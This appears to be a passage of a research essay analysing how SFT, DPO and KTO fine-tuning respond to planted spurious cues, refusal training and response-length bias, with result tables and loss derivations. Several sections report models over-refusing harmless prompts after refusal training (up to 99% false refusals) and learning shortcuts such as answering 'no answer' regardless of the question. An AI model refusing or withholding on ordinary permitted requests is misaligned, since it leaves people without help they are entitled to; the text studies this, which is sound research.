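| Dataset | SFT, 10% | SFT, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% | KTO, 10% | KTO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, keyword | 46.6 | 46.9 | 30.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| Documents, date | 39.9 | 42.3 | 31.1 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Documents, late position | 43.9 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
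| Maths, common words | 55.1 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Maths, narrow range | 53.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Instructions, word limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Instructions, excluded word | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Instructions, tiny vocabulary | 38.5 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |

SFT beats both preference methods on all three document datasets in the table, but both preference methods beat SFT on maths by more than 10 percentage points. These gaps are already present at 10% contamination. Raising contamination from 10% to 90% usually changes accuracy much less, and sometimes increases it.

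The next table gives that change, in percentage points, for each model size. It leaves out the two instruction datasets on which SFT scored zero.

| Dataset | SFT 3B | SFT 8B | SFT 70B | DPO 3B | DPO 8B | DPO 70B | KTO 3B | KTO 8B | KTO 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, keyword | −2.0 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.6 | −5.2 | +2.3 |
| Documents, date | +0.7 | +0.6 | +5.9 | −1.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
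| Documents, late position | −12.6 | −12.3 | −10.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Maths, common words | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Maths, narrow range | +6.4 | +11.6 | +13.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −3.2 | −5.8 | −5.6 |
| Instructions, tiny vocabulary | −6.0 | −2.8 | −8.0 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −4.2 | +2.8 | −3.2 | +4.8 |

The late-position and narrow-range results are the most consistent, because each method changes accuracy in the same direction at all three model sizes. On the narrow-range problems, accuracy rises with SFT, falls by about a point or less with DPO, and falls by 3 to 6 points with KTO. Small changes elsewhere could easily be chance. Every accuracy on the maths datasets is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test questions, and a score near 80% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

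Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust, but they call the evidence inconclusive. The late-position results weakly support this, since the 70B model has the smallest falls under every method. On the tiny-vocabulary dataset, however, it has the largest falls under SFT and DPO.

The other two instruction datasets provide little evidence about false cues because almost every model failed on them at both contamination rates. One exception was the 3B model trained with DPO, which scored 34.0% and 31.7% on the excluded-word dataset, while the 70B model scored 0.3% and 0%. Without the untrained models' scores, there is no way to tell whether DPO taught the 3B model something or preserved an ability it already had.

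### The explanation Shuieh and colleagues offer

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task. They suspect that SFT does well on documents because learning to reproduce the whole correct answer helps the model attend to useful context, while preference methods may overemphasise any word pattern that correlates with correctness. For maths, they describe SFT as more susceptible to shortcuts and suggest that pairwise training separates correct from incorrect reasoning steps more sharply.

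KTO's results count against the pairwise explanation, because KTO doesn't compare the answers in a pair and still scores above DPO in three of the four maths averages. The claim about SFT and shortcuts in maths also fits the table poorly, because SFT's accuracy rises with contamination in both maths datasets, by 10.5 points in the narrow-range one. If the false cue were causing SFT's low scores, nine times as many contaminated examples should have lowered those scores further.

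Shuieh and colleagues do not explain the rise. Changing an answer to fall between 1 and 5 means rewriting the end of its solution, so the contaminated examples may differ from the others in wording as well as in answer range. SFT trains directly on that wording and might benefit if the rewritten solutions resemble how the starting model already solves problems, but nobody has tested this.

### Low scores that don't depend on the cue

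On the keyword dataset, DPO scores 30.5% and 30.7% at the two contamination rates, about 16 points below SFT each time. If reliance on the keyword explained the low accuracy, accuracy should fall as the keyword becomes a better guide to the chosen answer. Assuming the uncontaminated pairs don't differ in the keyword, it identifies the chosen answer 55% of the time at 10% contamination and 95% of the time at 90%. Yet DPO's accuracy differs by only 0.2 points between the two rates, and the averages for KTO and for the date dataset change only slightly more.

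One would also expect a flat score if DPO had learned the cue completely at both contamination rates. Under feature ambiguity, the rejected answers never contain the cue, so DPO's optimum in the one-feature calculation is 100% at either rate. The lower rate is therefore a weak control for DPO, and a version of each dataset without the cue would have been a better one.

The DPO models probably did not learn the cues completely, because their scores are similar across different cues. Over the three document datasets and both rates, the 3B model scores between 25.5% and 27.8%, the 8B model between 29.5% and 31.2%, and the 70B model between 33.4% and 34.9%. If the models had learned the cues completely, a keyword, a date and the position of the answer in the passage would all have to lower scores by almost exactly the same amount. A simpler explanation is that none of the cues had much effect,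 and that the models would have scored roughly the same without them.

Flat scores also don't show that SFT ignored the keyword, because a model can add "was" to a correct answer without making it wrong, and almost any correct solution to a maths problem can contain "the". A direct measure would be how often the keyword appears in the models' responses, which the one-feature calculation predicts to be about 10% and 90% for SFT. Shuieh and colleagues did not report this frequency, so their keyword results can't show whether any of the three methods amplified the keyword.

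### SFT's fall in the late-position condition

SFT shows the clearest sign of a learned shortcut in these document datasets. When correct answers almost always lie in the last 70% of the passage, SFT's average accuracy falls from 43.9% to 32.0%, and all three model sizes lose more than 10 points. DPO loses 0.4 points on average, and KTO loses 1.2.

Answer position can be a useful cue even when the cued region covers 70% of a passage. If correct answers are spread evenly through the passages in the uncontaminated examples, the first 30% of the passage would hold about 27% of the training answers at 10% contamination and only 3% at 90%. SFT on the second set would therefore do little to teach a model to look for answers in the opening of a passage.

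The size of the fall fits this account. If answers are also spread evenly through the test passages, a model that gets 43.9% right and then stops using the first 30% of each passage should drop to about 31%, and SFT scored 32.0%. I inferred this from the averages, since Shuieh and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for early and late answers. Restricting where the answer lies may also have changed the mix of questions, for instance by removing those about someone's early life or career, which Wikipedia passages often cover first.

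SFT can learn this shortcut because the pattern is visible in the chosen answers alone. For DPO and KTO, the source of the rejected answers also matters. If those also came mostly from the later part of the passage, position would hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones, and the preference methods would have little to learn from it. In the Márquez sample, both answers repeat sentences from the passage. That pair comes from the date dataset, but it shows that a rejected answer can be text from the same document that doesn't answer the question.

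### Unequal training

DPO and KTO may also have resisted the cues because they barely changed the models. The three methods had very different training settings.

| Setting | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Examples per update | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| $\beta$ | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |

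With 512 examples per update, one pass through a small dataset takes few updates. Shuieh and colleagues do not state the sizes of their training sets, but GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, according to *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024). If their GSM8K training set contained each problem once, DPO made about 15 updates and SFT about 44. KTO made about 29 if each pair became two examples, or about 15 otherwise.

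The optimiser's settings indicate that it belongs to the Adam family, so the size of each update depends mainly on the learning rate. All three training methods used the same schedule, in which the learning rate rises to its peak over the first tenth of training and then falls linearly. Multiplying the peak learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough idea of how far training could move the model. By that measure, SFT could move the model 20 times as far as DPO and 6 to 12 times as far as KTO.

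DPO's learning rate in the Scale AI experiment was not unusually low. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly released models, describes DPO runs at still lower rates, from $7\times10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$. But those runs used 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, at least 20 times as many examples as GSM8K has. They also averaged the log-ratios over the length of each answer and set $\beta$ to 5, so the rates aren't directly comparable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a higher rate of $10^{-5}$ with $\beta=0.1$ for Meta's own DPO training. The Scale AI experiment stands out for combining a modest learning rate with so few updates. KTO's rate was also only 1.7 times DPO's, below the factor of 2 to 10 that Ethayarajh and colleagues found usually works best.

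The results follow the same order. Across the five document and maths datasets in the table of changes, going from 10% to 90% contamination changed accuracy by an average of 5.8 points for SFT, 2.2 for KTO and 0.6 for DPO, counting rises and falls alike. On 500 maths questions, 0.6 points is three questions. Two DPO models trained on such different datasets would be unlikely to score so similarly if training had changed either one much.

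The claim that the preference runs barely changed the models is still an inference, and it is better supported for DPO than for KTO. KTO lost 3 to 6 points on the narrow-range problems at every model size, which suggests that its training had some effect. Either measuring the KL divergence from the starting models or testing those models on the same questions would settle the matter.

### Where the untrained models stood

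Shuieh and colleagues give no accuracy for the models before training, but others have published GSM8K scores for them, though with different prompts. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the documentation page for its smaller models, lists 77.7% for the 3B model and 84.5% for the 8B model, with eight worked examples in the prompt. A user in the online discussion *GSM8K Evaluation Result* tested the 8B model with five worked examples and got 79.7% or 82.3%, depending on how strictly the software matched the answer. The LLM Stats leaderboard *GSM-8K (CoT)* lists 95.1% for the 70B model.

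The table sets these figures beside the range of scores for each trained model over the two maths datasets and both contamination rates.

| Model | Published score before this training | After SFT | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 77.7% | 46.8–54.6% | 67.4–69.2% | 68.2–71.4% |
| 8B | 79.7–84.5% | 51.0–62.6% | 79.2–80.2% | 75.2–81.6% |
| 70B | 95.1% | 62.2–75.8% | 85.4–86.8% | 82.0–90.4% |

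None of the trained models beats the highest published score for its starting model. Preference methods were found to excel at maths, but DPO and KTO may have scored higher than SFT because they did less harm. SFT left the 8B model at least 17 points below the lower of its published scores, and the other two models about 20 points or more below theirs. Training the models to imitate the GSM8K solutions seems to have made them worse at problems they could already solve.

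After DPO, the 8B model scores close to where it started. The 3B and 70B models score 8 to 10 points below their published figures after DPO, which doesn't fit so well with the idea that DPO barely changed them. Some of that gap could come from the prompt. Published scores for the 8B model differ by almost 5 points, and Shuieh and colleagues don't describe how they prompted the models in their maths tests.

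No similar check is possible for documents, because Meta lists QuAC scores only for its pretrained models, before any instruction training, and measures them by word overlap with the reference answer. It seems likely that SFT's lead on documents has more to do with the form of the answers than with false cues. In the Márquez sample, the chosen and rejected answers are both single statements taken almost word for word from the passage. SFT would teach the model to answer in that form, but DPO would do little to teach it because both answers share it. An earlier round of SFT on similar data would have taught the model this form, but here DPO started from Meta's general-purpose models.

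*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports a partly similar result for computer code. The task is to fill a gap in the middle of a program, so the model has to stop at exactly the right place. SFT on the chosen completions matched or beat the best contrastive method, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. According to the paper, SFT imitates short completions that end where they should, while DPO can favour anything that differs from the rejected completion, including text that runs past the gap. DPO did not collapse on the document questions, but the code result shows that SFT can beat DPO on the same pairs for reasons unrelated to a planted cue.

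### A later test in which the cue points to the wrong answer

Nobody appears to have repeated the 162-model experiment. Jia and Wu (2026) ran the closest later test in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, where they put the cue in the prompt. They took 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and wrote "(Reward: 5)" next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B either with SFT on the correct letter or with DPO on pairs of the correct letter and a random wrong one.

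At test time, a wrong option carried the high reward instead of the correct one. This showed whether a model followed the cue, which accuracy in the Scale AI experiment could not reliably show for a harmless keyword. After SFT, the model gave the marked wrong option the highest score on 99.0% of questions, compared with 6% when no rewards were shown. After DPO, it did so on 80.9% with $\beta=0.05$ and 61.9% with $\beta=0.1$, compared with 6% and 14% without rewards. The models therefore learned to follow the cue under both methods, but did so more often after SFT.

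The difference in results between the two values of $\beta$ fits the calculation in the previous section. Jia and Wu also tried $\beta=0.5$, but that model gave option A the highest score on every question, with or without the cue, so its result can't be used to measure reliance on the rewards. In the runs with saved logs, DPO ranked all the training pairs correctly by the end at every value of $\beta$, but correct rankings in training don't guarantee that DPO has changed which answer the model puts first.

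The comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier one. SFT and DPO both ran for two passes through the data, but SFT's learning rate was ten times as high, $5\times10^{-5}$ against $5\times10^{-6}$. The DPO models began their responses with reasoning, and the short test ended before they reached an answer. Jia and Wu therefore compared the scores for the option letters as the next token, which may not match the answers the models would have given. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO model favoured option A on about three quarters of questions when no rewards were present. Even so, it gave the marked wrong option the top score on 52% to 58% of the questions where that option wasn't A.

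In their main tests on three families of models, Jia and Wu found that SFT models chose the marked wrong option 97% to 100% of the time, yet answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly when they removed the rewards. A model can therefore depend almost completely on a cue when the cue is present and still do well without it. The flat SFT scores for keywords and dates in the Scale AI experiment could hide this kind of dependence.

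Even a contamination rate of 10% may have a large effect. In another test, Jia and Wu added rewards to only 10% of the training questions. When the high reward then marked a wrong option, Qwen3 answered 10.4% of questions correctly and Google's Gemma 8.0%, though they still got about 88% and 81% right with no rewards shown. Each model had only one SFT run, and a label that marks the correct option is a much stronger cue than a date in an answer. But the Scale AI experiment compared two contaminated datasets each time, so if models can also learn weaker cues at 10%, a small change between the datasets could hide a large effect that both share.

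## Missing answers and missing words

The ninth dataset in the Scale AI experiment reduced accuracy more than any of the other eight. In its contaminated examples, the planted pattern is a chosen response of "no answer" to every question about a document. Shuieh and colleagues found that as contamination rose from 10% to 90%, average accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8% for SFT, from 30.7% to 20.0% for KTO, and from 30.9% to 28.4% for DPO.

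| Method | 3B, 10% | 3B, 90% | 8B, 10% | 8B, 90% | 70B, 10% | 70B, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2 | 12.2 | 48.2 | 13.3 | 47.2 | 7.0 |
| DPO | 26.7 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| KTO | 28.2 | 21.9 | 29.7 | 6.9 | 34.1 | 31.2 |

SFT lost at least 32 percentage points at every model size. KTO's average combines very different results. The 8B model fell to 6.9%, the lowest score in the table, while the 70B model lost only 2.9 points. On the other three document datasets, the 8B model never scored below 25.7% after KTO, so the 6.9% is unlikely to be ordinary variation between test scores. One run per setting is too few to tell why only the 8B model collapsed, but the collapse shows that training on bad answers as well as good ones does not always prevent this shortcut.

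### Why imitation is exposed

A model at the SFT optimum reproduces a pattern as often as it appears in the chosen answers, and here nine in ten chosen answers are just "no answer". A rough calculation shows how much this could lower accuracy. Suppose a model withholds answers as often as its training examples do, whatever the question. At 10% contamination it attempts 90% of the questions, so a score of 46.5% means it gets about 52% of its attempts right. If it attempts only 10% of questions and is equally accurate on those, it scores about 5%, compared with the 70B model's actual score of 7.0%.

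The estimate is crude because Shuieh and colleagues reported accuracy, not how often each model withheld an answer. Some test passages may also lack the information asked for, in which case "no answer" would be correct. But accuracy is a much better guide here than it was for keywords, because "no answer" takes the place of a correct answer.

DPO's resistance is harder to interpret. If the rejected responses attempted an answer, DPO's optimum is to withhold every time, even at 10% contamination, as with the keyword and date cues. The DPO models withheld far less often than that. This is likely because their training was short and because DPO can rank its pairs correctly while hardly changing what the model writes. For example, suppose the starting model withholds 0.1% of the time and DPO multiplies the odds of withholding by seven. The implicit reward then ranks "no answer" above the attempted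 answer in every contaminated pair, but the model still withholds on only 0.7% of questions. SFT's loss, by contrast, stays high until "no answer" becomes a likely response.

### Two kinds of trait word in one sentence

A study of gender stereotypes seems to favour SFT. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) had models complete sentences such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. Each completion had to include at least one "agentic" word, such as "ambitious" or "decisive", and at least one "communal" word, such as "caring" or "loyal". The prompt didn't mention this requirement, so the models had to learn it in training.

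Llama 3.1 8B used both agentic and communal words in 99.87% of its outputs after SFT, but in 4.51% after DPO. Of the DPO outputs, 18.36% had only agentic words, 10.85% only communal words, and 66.29% neither. Mahesh concludes that preference pairs can express a ranking but not a requirement for two things at once, and that DPO taught the model to avoid gendered language.

The evidence for learned avoidance is weak, because Mahesh gives no results for the 8B model before training. Three other models not trained for the task (GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B) used neither kind of word in about 80% to 87% of outputs and never combined the two. If the 8B model started out the same way, DPO made trait words more common.

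The claim about logic doesn't follow from the DPO loss either. Containing both kinds of word can be treated as a single feature that every chosen answer has and every rejected answer lacks. DPO's loss then keeps falling as sentences with both become more likely relative to the rejected ones. The problem may instead be the choice of rejected answers. In Mahesh's example, the chosen answer is "ambitious and caring in their innovative designs" and the rejected one is "ambitious and driven to create bold structures". If the other pairs are similar, DPO only compares balanced sentences with one-sided ones. This does little to reduce the probability of neutral sentences, which the model probably wrote most often before training. SFT doesn't have this problem because giving balanced sentences a high probability leaves less for all other sentences.

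The comparison was also not entirely fair to DPO. Mahesh trained both methods for three passes through 750 examples or pairs, in batches of 16, and repeated each run with three random seeds. But SFT's learning rate was four times DPO's ($2\times10^{-4}$ against $5\times10^{-5}$), and the training sentences differed. The SFT examples came from 18 sentence templates filled with words from the two trait lists, and the test counted words from those same lists. Mahesh treats SFT's use of all 100 possible word pairs as evidence that the model learned to combine traits, but the filled templates would teach those combinations directly.

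Mahesh reports that DPO's training loss converged, so longer training might not have helped. A fairer test would run SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs, include neutral sentences among the rejected answers, and try several learning rates for each method.

The trait words were also what the training was meant to teach, so DPO's failure to produce them is not a shortcut. SFT reproduces what nearly all of its examples have in common, which explains both its success here and its collapse on the omission dataset.

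### Learning to refuse

Developers often train models to withhold answers in some cases, such as when a request is harmful or a question can't be answered. The shortcut is to withhold answers regardless of the question. Researchers usually test for this by measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Models trained by SFT on refusals alone learn this shortcut quickly. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models this way and tested them on 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. After ten updates of 32 examples each, three models refused at least 96% of the prompts. The other two were refusing more than 80% within 30 updates. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports a similar experiment with six models and five categories of harmful request, using about 700 refusals each time. The resulting models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts.

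The habit of declining to answer can also spread to an unrelated subject. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the factual questions that a model had got wrong in all 256 attempts and changed their training answers to "I don't know". After SFT on this data, the model declined to answer 91.3% of the GSM8K maths problems, up from 0.7% before training, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

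None of these three experiments includes a DPO run on the same data. The next table gives false refusal rates from two projects that tested models after SFT, then trained the same models with DPO and tested them again. The Hausa results come from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), and the Arabic results come from Zbib and colleagues.

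| Language | Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, 3,000 examples | Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Hausa, 10,000 examples | Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Arabic | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Arabic | Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Arabic | ALLaM 7B | 19.4% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Arabic | Llama 3 8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 31.3% |

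The Hausa experiment suits this comparison better because SFT used the chosen responses from the same dataset as DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse. But their prompts all come from a collection about harmful requests, so the dataset has no examples of answering harmless ones. Ranking refusals above harmful answers should, if anything, make refusals more common.

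The low false refusal rate after DPO may mean that the effects of SFT disappeared, not that DPO taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With 3,000 examples, SFT raised the language quality of refusals from 0.021 to 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after DPO it was back at 0.023. Helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 25.6% to 18.0% after SFT and returned to 25.5% after DPO. The model after DPO therefore behaves much like the model before any training.

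The Arabic results are mixed, even though DPO had an advantage in its data. For the four models in the table, 95% of the SFT examples were ordinary answers and 5% were refusals. The DPO data included 10,000 pairs that ranked a helpful answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal. False refusals still rose in Llama. In the three models where they fell, refusals of harmful prompts also fell, by 3 to 7 points. DPO seems to have made those three models less inclined to refuse in general, and Llama more inclined to. When the harmless pairs in the DPO data ranked two helpful answers instead, one Llama run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts.

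### When withholding is the right response

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three models on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying image, so a refusal was usually correct. The models refused 14% to 35% of these questions before training and 88% to 95% after SFT. After DPO, two models refused only 31% and 40%, while the third refused 89%.

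Suresh and colleagues tested two other contrastive objectives. ORPO, which adds a contrastive term to the SFT loss, gave refusal rates of 84% to 94%. SimPO, which has no SFT term and no reference model, gave 20% to 39%. ORPO's similarity to SFT suggests that imitating the refusals had more effect than contrasting them with attempted answers.

No version of any model refused when asked to explain what was in each of 176 images. The training data may have helped, as the benchmark's own paper, *MoHoBench* (2025), describes mixing 5,000 refusal pairs with 5,000 ordinary pairs to prevent excessive refusals. Describing an image is also an easy test, and it doesn't show whether the models would refuse an answerable question that resembles an unanswerable one. After SFT, 30.8% of one model's responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer.

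### Cases where DPO withholds more

DPO can also make a model withhold answers more broadly than SFT does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to make Llama 3 8B stop answering questions about 20 real people. SFT trained it to give replies such as "I don't know". DPO used the same kind of reply as the chosen answer and the model's original answer as the rejected one. Both runs included extra SFT on correct answers about 20 other people, to limit the damage to other answers.

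After either method, the model scored zero on a combined measure of how well it answered questions about another 20 people, whom it was not supposed to forget. The measure is a harmonic mean, so one component near zero can bring the whole score to zero, and the two models may not have been equally damaged. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 51% to 25% after SFT and to 9% after DPO. DPO may have reduced accuracy more because it also lowers the probability of the original answers, which have the same short factual form as quiz answers.

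In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO followed SFT and used preference pairs chosen by standard sampling. Safety reached 100%, but accuracy on a test for excessive refusal dropped as low as 51.82%.

### How far SFT avoids shortcuts

The claim that SFT avoids shortcuts clearly fails when most of the chosen answers share the unwanted pattern, but it holds up better when the pattern is rare. With 10% of chosen answers withheld, SFT scored 46.5% on document questions, almost the same as its 46.6% on the keyword dataset at that contamination rate.

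Even a small share of refusals in the training data can make a model refuse more harmless prompts, though. In the Arabic experiment, only 5% of the SFT examples were refusals, all in response to harmful prompts, yet false refusals roughly doubled in Llama and both Qwen models. SFT's matching condition sets the average refusal rate on the training prompts, but it doesn't determine which new prompts the model will treat as harmful.

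More examples of good answers may not fix this, but a contrastive loss can help if the rejected responses in its pairs withhold the answer. In the experiment on forgetting people, Yuan and colleagues replaced the extra SFT with a loss that favoured the correct answer over "I don't know" for the 20 other people. The score for people the model was supposed to remember rose from zero to 0.53, close to the original model's 0.61.

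## Response length

Experimenters planted most of the cues discussed so far. Length is a cue that already occurs in ordinary preference data, because raters often prefer the longer of two answers. Models trained on their choices tend to write more. Unlike a closing phrase, length is sometimes relevant to quality, since some requests call for a long answer.

### Lengths before and after DPO

The early evidence came mainly from RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with two model-written answers, one intended to be helpful and the other unhelpful. They mostly used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a reward model's score, but also ran DPO.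 The table gives average response lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | All answers in the data | Before training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 169 | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 236 | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 45 | 59 | 68 | 94 |

DPO lengthened the answers every time, though less than PPO did. The average lengths for the preference data include rejected answers, so they can't show whether DPO's answers became longer than the chosen ones. The starting models had gone through SFT on other data, so the results compare DPO with those checkpoints rather than with SFT on the chosen answers.

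DPO seems to have learned little from WebGPT and Stack beyond a preference for longer answers. Its implicit reward ranked 57% of WebGPT test pairs and 62% of Stack pairs correctly, only about one and two points better, respectively, than always picking the longer answer. On RLCD it reached 78%, well above what length alone would give.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's outputs directly with the chosen answers. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries. In HH, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7; in TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. DPO's answers were about twice as long, and longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected answers, which is amplification in the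 strict sense. On HH, DPO's answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

A later experiment with the same model found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO. The resulting models' answers averaged 250 tokens on HH and 54 on TL;DR. Several methods in their HH comparison averaged between 246 and 254 tokens, which suggests that many answers hit a limit near 256. If so, some of the extra length may come from models failing to stop rather than from fuller answers.

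DPO doesn't always make answers longer. Lu and colleagues also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 preference pairs. The answers from Tulu 2 13B, which had only been through SFT, grew from 262 tokens to 372. Those from Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 421 to 422, probably because Meta had already trained it with preference methods.

### How length enters the DPO loss

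The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ell_t(y),\qquad \ell_t(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio for token $t$. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and another has 300, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, so the longer answer has three times the reward for the same change per token.

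The next table shows how this affects the loss. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the weight is the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ that scales the gradient.

| Log-ratio per token | Chosen answer | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 300 tokens | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| +0.02 | 100 tokens | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| −0.02 | 300 tokens | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
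| −0.02 | 100 tokens | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Length increases the size of the reward, whether it is positive or negative, so if training has made both answers less likely, the longer one has the lower reward.

The gradient is also a sum over tokens. If a parameter raises the log-probability of every token equally, as a lower chance of stopping roughly does, a winning answer of 300 tokens pushes it up by 300 and a losing answer of 100 tokens pushes it down by 100, for a net push of 200 upwards. When the shorter answer wins, the net push is 200 downwards. The two pairs have equal weights at the start of training, so they would cancel out. Once the per-token log-ratio has reached 0.02, the upward push is $0.1\times0.40\times200=8$ and the downward push is $0.1\times0.60\times200=12$, so the two pairs together would undo the drift towards length.

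The sum therefore does not favour long answers by itself, but it lets DPO strongly exploit a length imbalance in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, states that the gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen answers are systematically longer. Lu and colleagues go further and describe a dependence on length within the algorithm itself, where a longer chosen answer receives an overestimated reward and so contributes more to the gradient. A longer answer does contribute more terms, but a larger margin also reduces the pair's weight.

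*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) bases a different argument on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The derivative is larger for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and in the parameter gradient the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the probability of the same answer. This cancels the difference, so the gradients of the two log-probabilities have coefficients of equal size, whatever the answers' lengths.

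Balancing a dataset by length may not be enough to remove a bias towards longer answers. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each size of length gap. The correlation between length and the reward model's scores fell from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. They tested separate reward models rather than DPO, but DPO could also reward other features that tend to come with length.

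### Whether DPO is already normalised for length

*SimPO* (2024), which introduced the SimPO objective, describes DPO's reward as "implicitly normalized by the reference model". This is true at the start of training. If every token has a log-probability of −1 under the reference model, the two answers above have log-probabilities of −100 and −300, a gap due only to length. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so both answers start with an implicit reward of zero.

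However, the formula does not divide by the number of tokens, so length affects the rewards again as soon as training changes the token probabilities, as with the 0.2 and 0.6 above. DPO is normalised for the length effects already in the reference model, but not for those that appear during training. *SimPO* acknowledges in the same passage that a DPO model might still exploit a length bias in its data.

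### How a gap of four tokens could double the length

Chosen answers in HH are on average only 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones, which seems too little to explain a doubling in length. The earlier one-feature calculation can be repeated with length in place of the closing phrase.

Suppose a model stops after each token with the same small probability. SFT on the chosen answers would match their average of 79.6 tokens, which requires a stopping probability of 1.26%. This is a crude description of writing, but it gives about the right spread of lengths for HH, where the standard deviation is 74. If the two lengths in a pair vary independently, the small-margin formula for DPO gives each extra token a weight of

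$$\frac{2\times3.9}{\beta\,(74.0^2+73.3^2+3.9^2)}\approx\frac{0.00072}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, each extra token makes an answer 0.7% more likely relative to the reference model. This effect compounds over the answer, so the probability of stopping at each token falls to 0.54% and the average length rises to 184 tokens. With $\beta=0.5$ the average would be 90 tokens, and with $\beta=0.05$ the model would never stop.

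Park and colleagues tested the same three values of $\beta$ and also found that lower values gave longer answers. But their results differ from the calculation on the effect of a length penalty.

### Training only on long or short winners

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length by training Tulu 2 13B on the full UltraFeedback dataset and on two subsets of 27,000 pairs each. The chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained on each dataset using both DPO and their own method, SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers.

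The scores below are percentages. The average covers five benchmarks, including GSM8K for maths, TruthfulQA for resisting common falsehoods and IFEval for following explicit instructions.

| Training data | Method | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 40.56 | 37.17 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| Long winners only | DPO | 41.24 | 37.89 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
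| Long winners only | SamPO | 42.61 | 38.01 | 36.11 | 50.75 |
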